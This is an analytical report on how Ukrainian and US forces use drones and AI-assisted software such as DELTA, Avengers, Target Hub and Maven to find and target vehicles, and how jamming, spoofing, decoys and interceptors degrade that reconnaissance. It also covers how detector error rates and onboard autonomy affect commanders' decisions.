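Vezha lets several people watch the same stream, discuss it and log what they see. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from about early 2025 by another Washington think tank, describes how software ranks the streams so that analysts first watch those with the most activity, such as fighting or moving columns. Streams from flights over fairly empty fields rank last. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it could hinder the crew in the example, because a parked vehicle under a net produces no activity and the stream showing it might rank low until somebody notices the hull.

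Avengers searches the video for objects. Censor.NET's *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment* quotes the ministry describing it as a platform that detects enemy equipment, such as tanks, other combat vehicles and light vehicles. The description does not mention soldiers on foot, who make up a large part of what crews now look for. Almost 240,000 of the 820,000 engagement results that DELTA collected in a year concerned personnel.

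The Avengers team began as volunteers in 2022. According to CSIS, they first trained their software on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, where Russian columns were passing. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the columns stopped using those roads and the models lost most of their value. Drone footage was harder to work with because the angle, the resolution and the size of the objects kept changing. The team wrote common rules for labelling images and built a large training set. It also assembled a test set that shared no content with the training set, in which a tank might appear in an unusual colour, in a bush or under an anti-drone net. Small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model.

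These models use a lot of computing power, so for recorded footage the team used them only on the hardest material, such as low-resolution video from high altitude. People watched the clear footage from low-flying quadcopters. The team might therefore use software to search a recording of the tree line taken from 1,000 metres, but have a person watch one taken from 100 metres. At the time of the CSIS study, people still did most of the classifying and logging.

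Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, published performance figures for Avengers in October 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports them as 70 percent accuracy "for unique units" and an average detection time of 2.2 seconds, with night detection still in preparation. "Accuracy" here could mean sensitivity, the fraction of the vehicles present that a detector finds, or precision, the fraction of its alarms that are correct. The Ukrainian wording in Mezha's *Українська DELTA за два місяці верифікувала понад 130 тисяч знищених та пошкоджених* (2025) reads more like sensitivity, since it refers to detecting 70 percent of individual vehicles. On that reading, Avengers misses three vehicles in ten, and the figure doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms.

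### From coordinates to the shared map

Once the operator has decided that the shape is a hull, software calculates its coordinates from the drone's position and height and the camera's direction. An error in the drone's position shifts the coordinates by the same amount. In the earlier example, a camera misaligned by one degree put the target 64 metres off. If optical navigation also places the drone 40 metres too far forward, the error grows to 104 metres. The operator can reduce the error by finding a landmark, such as a track junction, in both the video and a satellite image.

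The operator then logs the vehicle, and it appears on DELTA's map with a screenshot and details. The map also takes in satellite images, radar, other sensors, GPS trackers and intercepted radio messages, according to LB.ua. DELTA runs on laptops, tablets and phones, so a junior commander can open the map too.

Some sensors need much less human help than video cameras do. Zvook, a network of microphones costing about $500 per station, listens for low-flying drones and missiles across some 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine. Software separates engine noise from cars, birds and voices and classifies it. Newer stations also measure the direction of the sound, so several together can fix the target's position and course. A detection usually reaches DELTA within 12 seconds. CSIS estimates that software replaces 99 percent of human labour in analysing sound and text, though people still do most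 of the work on video. The difference is plausible, since drone engines have a recognisable sound, while soldiers camouflage parked vehicles to make them hard to see.

Troops add more than 8 million objects to the map every month, or about three a second. In June 2026 they also logged 200,218 confirmed drone hits, roughly one for every 40 new objects. The ministry's total doesn't separate enemy vehicles from other kinds of object, and two crews may log the same vehicle. The total is therefore a better measure of activity on the map than of the number of Russian targets, and the ratio doesn't show what share of those targets Ukraine attacked.

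### From the map to a unit, and back

Someone now has to decide whether to attack the vehicle and with what. In March 2026 the 8th Corps of Ukraine's Air Assault Forces announced that it was the first to use Target Hub for this (LB.ua, *8 корпус ДШВ запровадив цифровий сервіс Target Hub для миттєвого знищення окупантів*, 2026). Previously, scouts recorded a target and then waited, sometimes up to three days, for approvals and orders to pass along the chain of command. With Target Hub, an operator sees the target, checks which unit can hit it and with which weapon, and sends the order in the same program. Target Hub also ranks targets and helps prevent two units from attacking the same one. The corps says the whole process takes minutes.

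The corps was advertising its own success, and it compared the slowest old cases with a typical new one without giving an average for either. A shorter delay would still matter a great deal, because the vehicle at the tree line could drive off in the time a telephone call takes. Part of the time saved comes from dropping paperwork and telephone approvals, so the module affects who checks an attack as well as how soon it happens.

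Target Hub began in one grouping of forces, where defence ministry developers spent two months revising it with the soldiers who used it. In October 2026, РБК-Украина described a less automated routine that also continues, in which pilots report a target to an officer, who passes it to a strike crew or the artillery.

After the attack, the crew uses the drone to look at the vehicle again and reports the result. A government innovation fund verifies the video of strikes that count towards the points scheme, according to *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The crew also files its mission in Mission Control, which replaced two paper forms. Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys unified drone command system in just two months* reports that Mission Control reached every corps and grouping within two months. Commanders from company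 level up to the General Staff can see its statistics.

Troops entered more than 1.8 million mission results in Mission Control in September 2026, up from about 196,000 a month at the start of the year, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). Much of this ninefold increase must come from better record-keeping. The commander-in-chief had already counted over 304,000 drone missions in November 2025, so the module missed many missions when it was new. It now also includes artillery.

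Mission Control breaks down drone missions for the armed forces as a whole, which the Unmanned Systems Forces' own flight log could not do. From March to the end of September 2026, drone operators reported nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions and just over 3 million strike missions. Reconnaissance made up about 54 percent of the two combined, compared with 39 percent in the Unmanned Systems Forces that autumn. The periods differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that ordinary brigades use a larger share of their flights for reconnaissance. The same reports include around 1.2 million supply missions by air and ground vehicles, nearly 500,000 interceptions and nearly 370,000 minelaying missions.

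### How the American Maven system differs

The US Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, covers much the same steps as Vezha, Avengers, the DELTA map and Target Hub. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the outcome. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* says the screen shows yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and places commanders have ruled out for attack. When a human decides to fire, users can send that decision directly to a weapon.

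The two differ most in who builds them. Palantir, an American software company, integrates the Maven Smart System and sells the licences. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, handled the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed functions that work with text. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that all oversight of the system move to the Chief Digital and AI Office. NGA's own image-analysis tool, also called Maven, is easy to confuse with Palantir's product.

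A centre inside Ukraine's defence ministry develops DELTA. Its chief technology officer, Serhii Zahriichuk, described plans to share the source code with partner countries, which could add their own features and receive Ukraine's updates (Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*). Ukrainian companies were to get access by the end of 2026, and the first foreign country in 2027. He expected early foreign users to test the system without relying on it in operations. A buyer of Maven depends more on its supplier for changes, but gets a product that large headquarters already use. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

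Maven is also spreading beyond targeting into other areas, including logistics, readiness and budgets. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Most published evidence about Maven's performance concerns speed. NGA's director said that a team of 20 at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used both Mavens to match or exceed a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Breaking Defense, 2025). Computer vision also helped NGA's analysts go through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. Neither result shows that the analysts found more real targets or made fewer mistakes.

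According to figures that became public around 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the same 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. Its training images came disproportionately from deserts, and it did worse in other landscapes. Newer test results do not appear to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figure. The agency may well have improved its models since those tests. In May 2026 it was inviting companies to submit theirs to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

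US intelligence and defence organisations also still rely mainly on people to interpret images, according to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026). SCSP, a think tank that wants faster adoption of image-analysis software, blames the institutions and considers the technology mature. The 60 percent figure gives some reason to doubt that the institutions are the only obstacle.

### What the drones do by themselves

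Navigation is the best-established autonomous function in fielded reconnaissance drones. The Vector, a winged drone from the German company Quantum Systems, navigates optically when jamming blocks satellite signals, and its radio switches frequencies by itself. When CSIS described the Vector, more than 500 were in service in Ukraine, and the company was still developing onboard software to recognise targets.

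Detection software is also in use, but mostly to help tired operators, as described earlier. Tracking usually begins after a person chooses the object. The drone stores an image of the object and keeps the camera or flight path locked on to it, even if it moves. Stepanenko points out that drones with this function cannot tell targets apart on their own, so an operator must first identify the vehicle.

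Developers report large gains from these functions. According to CSIS, which interviewed manufacturers and military officials, the range at which software recognises a target has risen from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. But in May 2025 a manufacturer said, after almost two years of tests, that machine vision was still "raw" and that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both accounts could be true, because reconnaissance drones carry better cameras than cheap attack drones, and the CSIS average may cover only systems that worked. The manufacturer's account deserves some extra weight because he was criticising a product he had an interest in selling.

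CSIS also credits autonomous navigation with raising the success rate of attack drones from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though the figures work out to between 3.5 and eight times. The result doesn't apply directly to reconnaissance. An attack drone succeeds if it reaches a vehicle its camera can see, but a reconnaissance drone can film the vehicle clearly and still report the wrong coordinates because it has misjudged its own position.

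Both sides were testing more ambitious systems in mid-2025. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that reportedly found and selected targets without an operator's approval. A Ukrainian company was testing a "mother drone" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Stepanenko considered it unclear how autonomous the mother drones were and concluded that neither side was using drones with artificial intelligence at scale. CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield, meaning systems that pursue a goal by themselves in unpredictable conditions. Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it produced that year.

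Both assessments are now more than a year old, and the number of drones with such functions has probably grown. In August 2026 the defence ministry gave Ukrainian manufacturers access to 5 million battlefield images for training their software, according to Тексти.org.ua's *Українські оборонні компанії отримали 5 млн фото з поля бою* (2026). That should improve detection on board the aircraft. But the manufacturers who spoke to РБК-Украина two months later still described software that points out possible targets and sorts data for people to use. Volkov's operators check the software's choices because, he says, trees confuse it and it sometimes mistakes the metallic glint of a puddle for a vehicle.

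### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can classify most image segments correctly and still be wrong in most of its alarms, because nearly all of the ground a drone films is empty. Suppose that software divides a day's video into a million segments, and that 1 percent of them, or 10,000, contain a vehicle. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent marks 9,000 of these and misses 1,000. If its false alarm rate is 5 percent, it also produces 49,500 false alarms from the 990,000 empty segments.

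| | Segments | Marked at the first look | Marked again at an independent second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Without a vehicle | 990,000 | 49,500 | 2,475 |
| Precision | | 15% | 77% |

Of the 58,500 alarms at the first look, only 9,000 are correct, a precision of about 15 percent. In general, if *p* is the fraction of segments with a vehicle, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

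precision = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*. To reach 90 percent precision in this example, the detector would have to mark no more than about one empty segment in a thousand.

Such a detector would still be useful. If an analyst needs five seconds per segment, checking all one million takes about 1,390 hours, while checking only the alarms takes 81. The analyst discards most of the alarms but still finds 9,000 vehicles. It is dangerous, however, to treat an unchecked alarm as a sighting and put it on the map.

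Good tasking also raises precision without any change to the software. If an intercepted message suggests that a tank company is hiding in one wood, the crew can film that wood instead of the whole district. If 10 percent of the segments then contain a vehicle, a million segments would yield 90,000 correct alarms and 45,000 false ones, a precision of 67 percent.

The published figures for real systems are hard to interpret for the same reason. If Avengers finds 70 percent of vehicles and has the invented 5 percent false alarm rate, its precision in the first example is about 12 percent. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it is about 88 percent. Shmyhal's figure is compatible with both results. Zvook's reported 1.6 percent of "false positives" could mean either the share of its alarms that are wrong, which would be excellent, or the share of harmless noises that set it off. NGA deals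 with millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* (2025). At 15 percent precision, every million would include about 850,000 mistakes.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates examines the 58,500 marked segments, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It confirms 90 percent of the 9,000 vehicles and 5 percent of the 49,500 false alarms, which leaves 8,100 correct alarms and 2,475 false ones. Precision rises to about 77 percent, but another 900 vehicles are missed, for a total of 1,900.

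In practice, the two detectors' errors are usually correlated. A puddle that glints like metal can trigger a false alarm in both for the same reason. If the second detector repeats 20 percent of the first's false alarms instead of 5, then 9,900 false alarms remain and precision falls to 45 percent. If it repeats half of them, precision is about 25 percent. Running identical software on the same image repeats every error and leaves precision at 15 percent. Detections of real vehicles are also correlated, because a vehicle that was easy to see the first time is easy to see the second time. This saves some correct alarms, but at most 900, while there are tens of thousands of false alarms to remove.

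A second look therefore helps most when it differs from the first. The crew can fly round to the other side of the puddle, where the glint disappears, or use a thermal camera to see whether the hull is warm, though decoys can defeat some of these checks. An intercepted radio message would be better still, because a puddle emits no radio signal. A second analyst watching the same stream in Vezha adds less, because he sees the same image, and even less if the software has already drawn a box round the object. If two units watch one stream and each logs the vehicle, the shared map may show two reports that look independent, and an officer would need to know that both came from the same flight.

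## What happens when drones are jammed, deceived or shot down

An opponent can disrupt drone reconnaissance in four ways. Jamming cuts the drone's link, and the picture disappears. False navigation signals put the target in the wrong place on the map. Decoys add false vehicles to the map, while camouflage keeps some real ones off it. Interceptors destroy the drone. A commander who loses the picture notices at once and can send another drone. Wrong coordinates and decoys are harder to deal with because they look the same on the map as accurate information.

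### Cut links and false positions

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the drone's video or its pilot's commands. When the video cuts out, the commander has only the target's last known position, which is soon out of date. If an armoured vehicle drives off at 20 kilometres an hour, ten minutes later it could be anywhere within 3.3 kilometres of that position, an area of about 35 square kilometres. Any relaying or target marking the drone was doing also stops, as Liukov of the Prytula Foundation points out.

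Jamming a drone's satellite navigation is less harmful than spoofing it. A jammed receiver gives no position, so the crew knows it must navigate some other way. In spoofing, the enemy transmits imitation satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a wrong position without showing any fault.

Suppose spoofing makes a drone report every position 250 metres too far east. The drone finds an enemy vehicle 200 metres east of a village, and the battalion commander has forbidden fire within 300 metres of that village. The map shows the vehicle 450 metres away from the village, so he approves an attack. Artillery shells would land 250 metres east of the vehicle, on ground that nobody has examined. An FPV drone pilot sent to the same position would see the vehicle on the way and hit it where it really is, inside the forbidden zone. Crews could find the error by comparing the video with landmarks,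 but that takes time, and they are most likely to skip the check when the target is about to move.

### Decoys and camouflage

A representative of Skyeton, which makes the Raybird reconnaissance drone, told РБК-Украина that crews could once find many objects fairly quickly in a single flight. He said finding and checking objects now takes much longer because the Russians hide their equipment better and put out dummies. He gave no figures, but if checking each object takes ten minutes instead of three, a crew with an hour over the area can check only six objects instead of 20, and headquarters gets reports on fewer objects from each flight.

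Better detection software would not solve the problem of dummies. If four out of ten tank-shaped objects in a district are dummies, then even with a detector that recognises the shape of a tank perfectly, only 60 percent of the objects it flags will be real tanks. As with false alarms, crews need evidence other than shape, and they usually have to keep the drone over the object for longer to collect it.

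Russia also uses decoys in the air. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) reports that foam-and-plywood drones make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks. They are meant to use up interceptors and overload the people and sensors that track incoming aircraft.

### Drones that hunt drones

Checking a suspicious object carefully also endangers the drone, because it has to stay nearby. Interceptor crews find reconnaissance drones with small, portable radars that soldiers can hide near the front, and with receivers that pick up the drones' powerful video transmitters. A pilot then steers an interceptor into the drone or detonates the interceptor beside it. Russia's Sokol-I, which Janes describes from Russian reports, is a hand-launched interceptor with a polystyrene body that flies at 150 kilometres an hour. Defence24's *Race for the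 skies* (2026) puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor at $1,000 to $2,000, though Military Times gives $3,000 to $5,000. Both estimates are much lower than the price of a typical winged reconnaissance drone.

Ukraine developed the tactic first. In *The Battle for the “Small Sky”*, Yan (2026) credits Ukrainian shootdowns in the summer of 2024 with crippling Russian artillery and air attacks, and with helping Ukraine assemble troops unseen before it invaded Russia's Kursk region. By April 2025, Russian crews were publishing videos of their own interceptions.

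In August 2025 an unnamed source in Russia's security services told the state agency TASS that Russian forces had almost completely neutralised Ukrainian aerial reconnaissance along the entire front. According to Lenta.ru, the source said Russian forces were shooting down nearly all Ukrainian reconnaissance drones, even those that flew higher than usual. The source cited a Ukrainian drone officer as confirmation.

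This was not true of the front as a whole. Brovdi's force alone flew about 2,050 reconnaissance missions a day that summer, which it could not have kept up if it had been losing nearly every drone. Rubicon, Russia's leading drone unit, claimed to have destroyed just over 1,300 reconnaissance drones from its founding to the end of 2025, fewer than the number of missions Brovdi's force flew in a day.

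But many of those flights were probably short trips by quadcopters. Winged drones fare much worse, and the trend that the TASS source exaggerated is real. Yan writes that by January 2026 the Ukrainian front had begun to "go blind". A reconnaissance commander told him that Russia had interceptor crews along the whole line, concentrated where it was attacking. An operator said that in those sectors a drone that flies two kilometres in and circles one spot for 20 minutes is certain to be shot down. Near Velyka Novosilka, a Russian supply hub 20 kilometres behind the front, any drone is shot down almost immediately.

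Interceptors can also stop a reconnaissance flight without hitting the drone. Yan describes a crew of the 37th Marine Brigade whose drone, a Gor, was on its way to find a target and correct artillery fire. Headquarters ordered it back because an interceptor had just destroyed another drone nearby. The crew hid the Gor in cloud, where it was safe but could not film the ground, and flew it home undamaged. The artillery lost its observer, and flights in that area stopped for a while.

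If Ukraine loses winged drones faster than it can replace them, the soldiers Yan interviewed expect to fly the rest only over the line of contact. A commander would still see infantry approaching his trenches but might miss armour gathering farther back. An operator from the 92nd Assault Brigade recalled once spotting an armoured column with his Shark drone early enough for Ukrainian forces to stop it before it reached their forward positions. He did not expect crews ever to fly as freely again as they had between 2022 and 2024.

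Russian crews face similar limits. A Ukrainian interceptor commander says in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s strike drones now fly with escorts* that Russian reconnaissance drones seldom cross the line as they used to. Orlan-10s make brief trips in and out, or fly too high for most interceptors. An interceptor pilot near Kostiantynivka says in the Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (2026) that Russian drones used to circle one place for an hour or two but now make a single loop and leave. Both men have an interest in saying that interception works. Defence24 still describes the Orlan-10 and the Zala drones as patrolling continuously and sending coordinates to missile launchers in real time, so interception has probably mainly shortened the drones' time over their targets, rather than kept them away.

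The totals of drones engaged do not show how much reconnaissance either side can still do. UK Defence Journal (2026) reports that Ukraine had verified more than 260,000 engagements of Russian drones through DELTA between January and 11 August 2026. Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council* (2026) relays an estimate of over 400,000 for the year so far, which comes from Ukrainian units and is not supported by independent data. Neither total separates reconnaissance drones from attack drones. President Zelenskyy put the average success rate for interceptors at over 60 percent, but in February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or about one for every four sorties. Pilots may not have found a target on many of those sorties, and the winter weather was bad for batteries and cameras.

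### The Reapers lost over Iran

The United States has lost large drones in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* cites a CBS News report of 11 Reapers lost by 9 March, and Stars and Stripes (2026) cited a congressional report's figure of 24 in May. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, now lists 45.

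That last number comes from a single Washington Post article of 13 August, which cited three officials. In June The Washington Times (2026) counted 28 Reapers lost in the Iran war and 17 that the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, had shot down over nine years, which also adds up to 45. Iran may well have brought down another 17 over the summer, since some strikes resumed after the April ceasefire, but someone may also have combined the losses from the two wars. The lower figures have separate support from an Air Force general, who told the Senate in May that his service had about 135 Reapers left, 30 fewer than before the war.

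If the figure of 45 is right, the United States lost 24 percent of the Air Force and Marine Corps' 185 Reapers. *US military loses roughly 25% of Reaper drone fleet in Iran war* (Turan, 2026) reports officials' explanation that the aircraft fly slowly and often low, which makes them fairly easy targets. Iran did not shoot all of them down. One official said that some crashed after their operators lost the communications link, but did not say how many or whether Iran had jammed it. A Reaper should then follow its lost-link procedure, so either the procedure failed or something else also went wrong.

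The Reaper losses in the Iran war may mean that headquarters in Asia or Africa that already had to wait for one now wait longer or go without. A Reaper can stay up for more than 24 hours with several kinds of sensor, and Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that no other aircraft was ready to take over its work for several regional commands (*The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*). The fleet of 135 was already well below the Air Force's stated operational minimum (Chomsky, 2026, *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum*).

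Commanders nonetheless had good reason to risk drones. In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine credited the Reapers with helping to keep crewed fighters from being shot down over hostile territory. That record ended in April, when the US military reported that an F-15E had been destroyed over Iran. During the rescue that followed, US forces deliberately destroyed two of their own transport aircraft, and a helicopter was damaged. A downed Reaper has no crew aboard to rescue. Estimates of a Reaper's cost range from $16 million, which the manufacturer confirmed, to $50 million, the Post's figure for the best-equipped aircraft.

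### Control by cable

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Jammers cannot disrupt this link, and the drone transmits no video by radio that the enemy could detect. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). Russian crews have also switched to fibre in some places. A Ukrainian drone operator told Gwara Media (2026) that 90 percent of the drones Russia uses for attacks in his part of Kharkiv region fly on fibre, and that Russia's cables have grown from 20 or 30 kilometres to 50.

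The National Guard's figure probably reflects attacks more than reconnaissance, since the fibre-optic drones that the Ukrainian government buys in bulk are FPV models. Cable suits a drone that flies one way to its target or hovers close to the front, but it suits a circling aircraft badly. A winged drone flying for two and a half hours at 80 kilometres an hour would need 200 kilometres of fibre, twice the length of the reels that a Chinese company sells on the Russian market (Safronov, 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*).

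Ukraine also depends on imported cable. The government delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and nearly as many again by April 2026, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026). Cable prices had been rising and fluctuating by a factor of two to six, so manufacturers with fixed-price contracts risked failing to deliver. The ministry now adjusts contract prices to the cost of fibre. A Khartiia Brigade officer said direct state deliveries covered at most about a third of what units needed (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026).

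An operator often has to carry three to five ground stations to his position because different makers' systems are incompatible (Verzun, 2026, *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line*). The ministry began testing a common ground station in April 2026.

A fibre-optic cable does not protect a drone from guns or interceptors. A Russian air defence platoon commander told the defence ministry that his men shoot down Ukraine's heavy fibre-optic copters with FPV drones, anti-aircraft guns and machine guns. He also put the chance of jamming one at "50-50", according to the Russian state newspaper Российская газета (2026). That figure is hard to believe because the control link uses no radio, though jamming might still disturb an onboard satellite receiver.

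### Relays, cheap aircraft and motherships

Relays keep the radio link but shorten each hop. One drone scouts while others pass its signal back over hills and past jammers. Liukov says that Russian reconnaissance drones increasingly use such chains, along with mesh networks, in which a signal can take another route if one aircraft drops out. A simple chain breaks if any aircraft is lost. If the scout and two relays each have a 90 percent chance of surviving the flight, all three survive only 73 percent of the time. A spare for each relay makes the chain much safer, but it then needs five aircraft instead of three, and each extra transmitter gives the enemy another signal to find.

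Cheaper aircraft make losses easier to bear. Manufacturers told РБК-Украина that a reconnaissance drone used to last dozens of flights, but crews now expect only a few successful missions. If a drone lasts three flights instead of 30, the cost of lost aircraft per flight is ten times higher. Russia has responded with simple models, such as the Knyaz Veshchiy Oleg and a reconnaissance version of the Molniya-2 strike drone, accepting shorter range and lower survivability in order to field more aircraft. Shephard Media's *April Drone Digest* describes a similar turn away from expensive drones in several countries.

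Liukov wants more cheap winged drones for daily work within a few dozen kilometres of the front, and says Ukraine is critically short of them. He still considers expensive aircraft irreplaceable at long distances. The Gor and the Raybird reach about 250 kilometres and fly at 3,500 to 5,500 metres. An army that bought only cheap drones could keep watching the front line despite heavy drone losses, but would see much less of the depots and reserves from which a commander can judge what the enemy will do next.

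The US Army plans to launch drones from the ME-11B HADES, a crewed, heavily modified Bombardier business jet. The jet would do its own reconnaissance from a safer distance and send drones with a range of 1,000 kilometres or more into defended airspace (Dnes.bg (2026)). The Army has not said whether the jet could recover them. If it cannot, each drone sent into defended airspace will be lost after one flight.

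Andrew Evans, a strategy director on the Army's intelligence staff, argues that over 70 or 80 years the HADES jet would be useful 99.9 percent of the time, and that the threat would be too great for it to fly in the other 0.1 percent. But 0.1 percent of 75 years is about 27 days, and the opening campaign against Iran lasted nearly six weeks. A major war with China or Russia, the case the Army had in mind when it considered whether such an aircraft could survive, could easily last longer. Staying outside the range of air defences would also not protect the jet while it is on the ground. In March 2026 an E-3, a large crewed radar aircraft, was damaged at its base in Saudi Arabia, and a later report described a direct hit.

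### Why onboard autonomy weakens control during the flight

Software that navigates, recognises objects and avoids interceptors lets a drone keep working without a link. But to intervene in a flight, a commander has to know what the drone is doing, have time to decide, and get an order through to it. More autonomy often makes at least one of these harder.

Suppose a fixed-wing drone leaves on a two-hour flight with its transmitter off so that the enemy cannot track its signal. Software steers it along a set route, marks possible vehicles and stores the images. Twenty minutes after launch, headquarters learns that the tanks it is looking for have moved to another wood. An officer could redirect a drone with a live link within a minute, but this one spends the remaining 100 minutes over the wrong wood, and nobody learns what it recorded until it lands.

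Even with a working link, events can move too fast for operators to react. Ukraine's Leleka-100 has an evasion system, nicknamed "Snitch", whose rear camera looks for interceptors. When the software detects one, the autopilot flies programmed manoeuvres to keep away until the interceptor's battery runs out, usually after a few minutes. A reconnaissance commander told Yan that no drone with the system had been shot down, although it could activate up to three times in a flight. Its makers had fitted it to about a hundred aircraft by January 2026. Both manufacturers and soldiers expected the advantage to shrink as the Russians adapted.

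The system's response is set in advance and may not be what the commander would choose. If his artillery is about to fire, he may prefer to risk the drone to keep the target in view for another minute. The autopilot will still turn the drone away unless the crew can switch the system off in time.

According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian defence industry source told TASS that artificial intelligence now lets one operator fly several FPV drones at once, switching between them while the others hold their course. An operator with four drones can watch each for only a quarter of the time on average, so he may notice a problem too late even if he is able to intervene in any of them.

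The commander therefore has to exercise more of his authority before launch. He can limit the area and length of the flight, decide what the drone should record, and set the conditions under which it turns back. This resembles mission command, except that a lieutenant can recognise when his orders have become pointless and do something else, while the software responds only to changes that somebody anticipated. On a pure reconnaissance flight, the usual result is late or useless information. If the drone can attack, the commander may be unable to call off a strike after learning that friendly troops have moved into the area.

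### Communications and images from outside

A satellite company or a foreign government can affect a whole army at once, while a jammer affects only one area. Many Ukrainian crews send their video to headquarters through Starlink, which an American company owns, and DELTA's map includes satellite images. If Starlink failed, a crew that controls its drone over a separate local radio link could still fly and watch its own screen. Headquarters would lose the video, so the company commander beside the crew would again see more than the general. Drones that carry a Starlink terminal would also lose their control link.

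Russia is trying to interrupt this connection from the ground. Российская газета repeats a claim by the war correspondent Dmitry Steshin that a new device called Volna Kupol Garant has cut Ukrainian drones off from Starlink along a highway. Each device is supposed to cover about 20 square kilometres, and roughly 20 are supposed to cover the whole road. Steshin supports the Russian war effort, and the newspaper reports no independent test. Even if the device works as he says, 20 of them would protect some 400 square kilometres, a small part of the front.

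Ukraine also depends on foreign intelligence, but it is harder to establish how much an interruption would hurt. The source who told TASS that Ukraine's own aerial reconnaissance was finished also said that its forces would be left with nothing if Washington stopped sharing intelligence. The second claim depends on the first, which the flight records contradict. Without American intelligence, Ukrainian crews could still search the ground near the front, where they fly thousands of missions a day. They would have more trouble finding targets beyond the reach of their drones and deciding where to send their few long-range aircraft.

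Ukrainian officers still take the dependence seriously. Oleksandr Pivnenko, who commands the National Guard, told the news agency Interfax-Ukraine that the country needs its own communications systems and satellites because it will face Russia permanently. Those satellites would let headquarters see places where interceptors keep drones out, and Ukraine would control access to the images. But satellites pass over at set times, and ordinary cameras cannot photograph through cloud, so a commander would still need an aircraft overhead to follow a moving vehicle.

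## Who decides when everyone can watch

When a platoon, a brigade staff and a general can all see the same picture, any of them could give the order. Live video could move authority to senior officers, while a shared map could move it to small units. Influence could also pass to people outside the chain of command, such as those who configure the software, set the rewards for hits, or supply the communications. In Ukraine, the evidence is strongest for shifts toward small units and suppliers.

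### Generals watching platoons

In 2009 P. W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, described "tactical generals", senior officers who use live video to direct small units themselves. A general who sees the armoured vehicle at the tree line as clearly as the company commander does may be tempted to tell him which gun to use. Sometimes the general should intervene, for instance if he knows of a friendly patrol nearby.

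Ukrainian headquarters can watch the fighting. Charter97's *Журналисты побывали в секретном штабе Украины* (2026) describes a military intelligence command centre in Zaporizhzhia where operators use dozens of drone feeds to follow Russian positions and coordinate strikes. Headquarters also intervene in individual flights. One recalled the 37th Marine Brigade's Gor drone mid-mission to save it from interceptors. But coordinating strikes and protecting scarce aircraft are ordinary headquarters work, and neither case shows a senior commander overruling a junior one on how to fight a local battle.

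Complaints from inside the army are more suggestive. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief by November 2026, wants more delegation, faster decisions and less centralisation, according to iPress's *Зміна парадигми українського командування* (2026). He presumably thinks subordinates have too little freedom. But the centralisation he dislikes may have little to do with video. Before Target Hub, scouts in the 8th Corps sometimes waited up to three days for approvals, and generals can cause such delays without watching drone feeds. None of these accounts covers Russian forces, so they can't show whether Russian generals intervene more often.

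A general can also follow only one or two streams at a time. If the 75,000 daily streams in DELTA last 20 minutes on average, about 1,040 are running at any moment. He will probably watch those showing something dramatic, which may not be where his judgement is most useful.

Even rare interventions can slow a unit down. Suppose a company commander orders 20 attacks a day and a general overrules one of them. If the commander then asks permission before every attack to avoid being overruled again, and each request takes five minutes, that one intervention leads to 100 minutes of delay a day.

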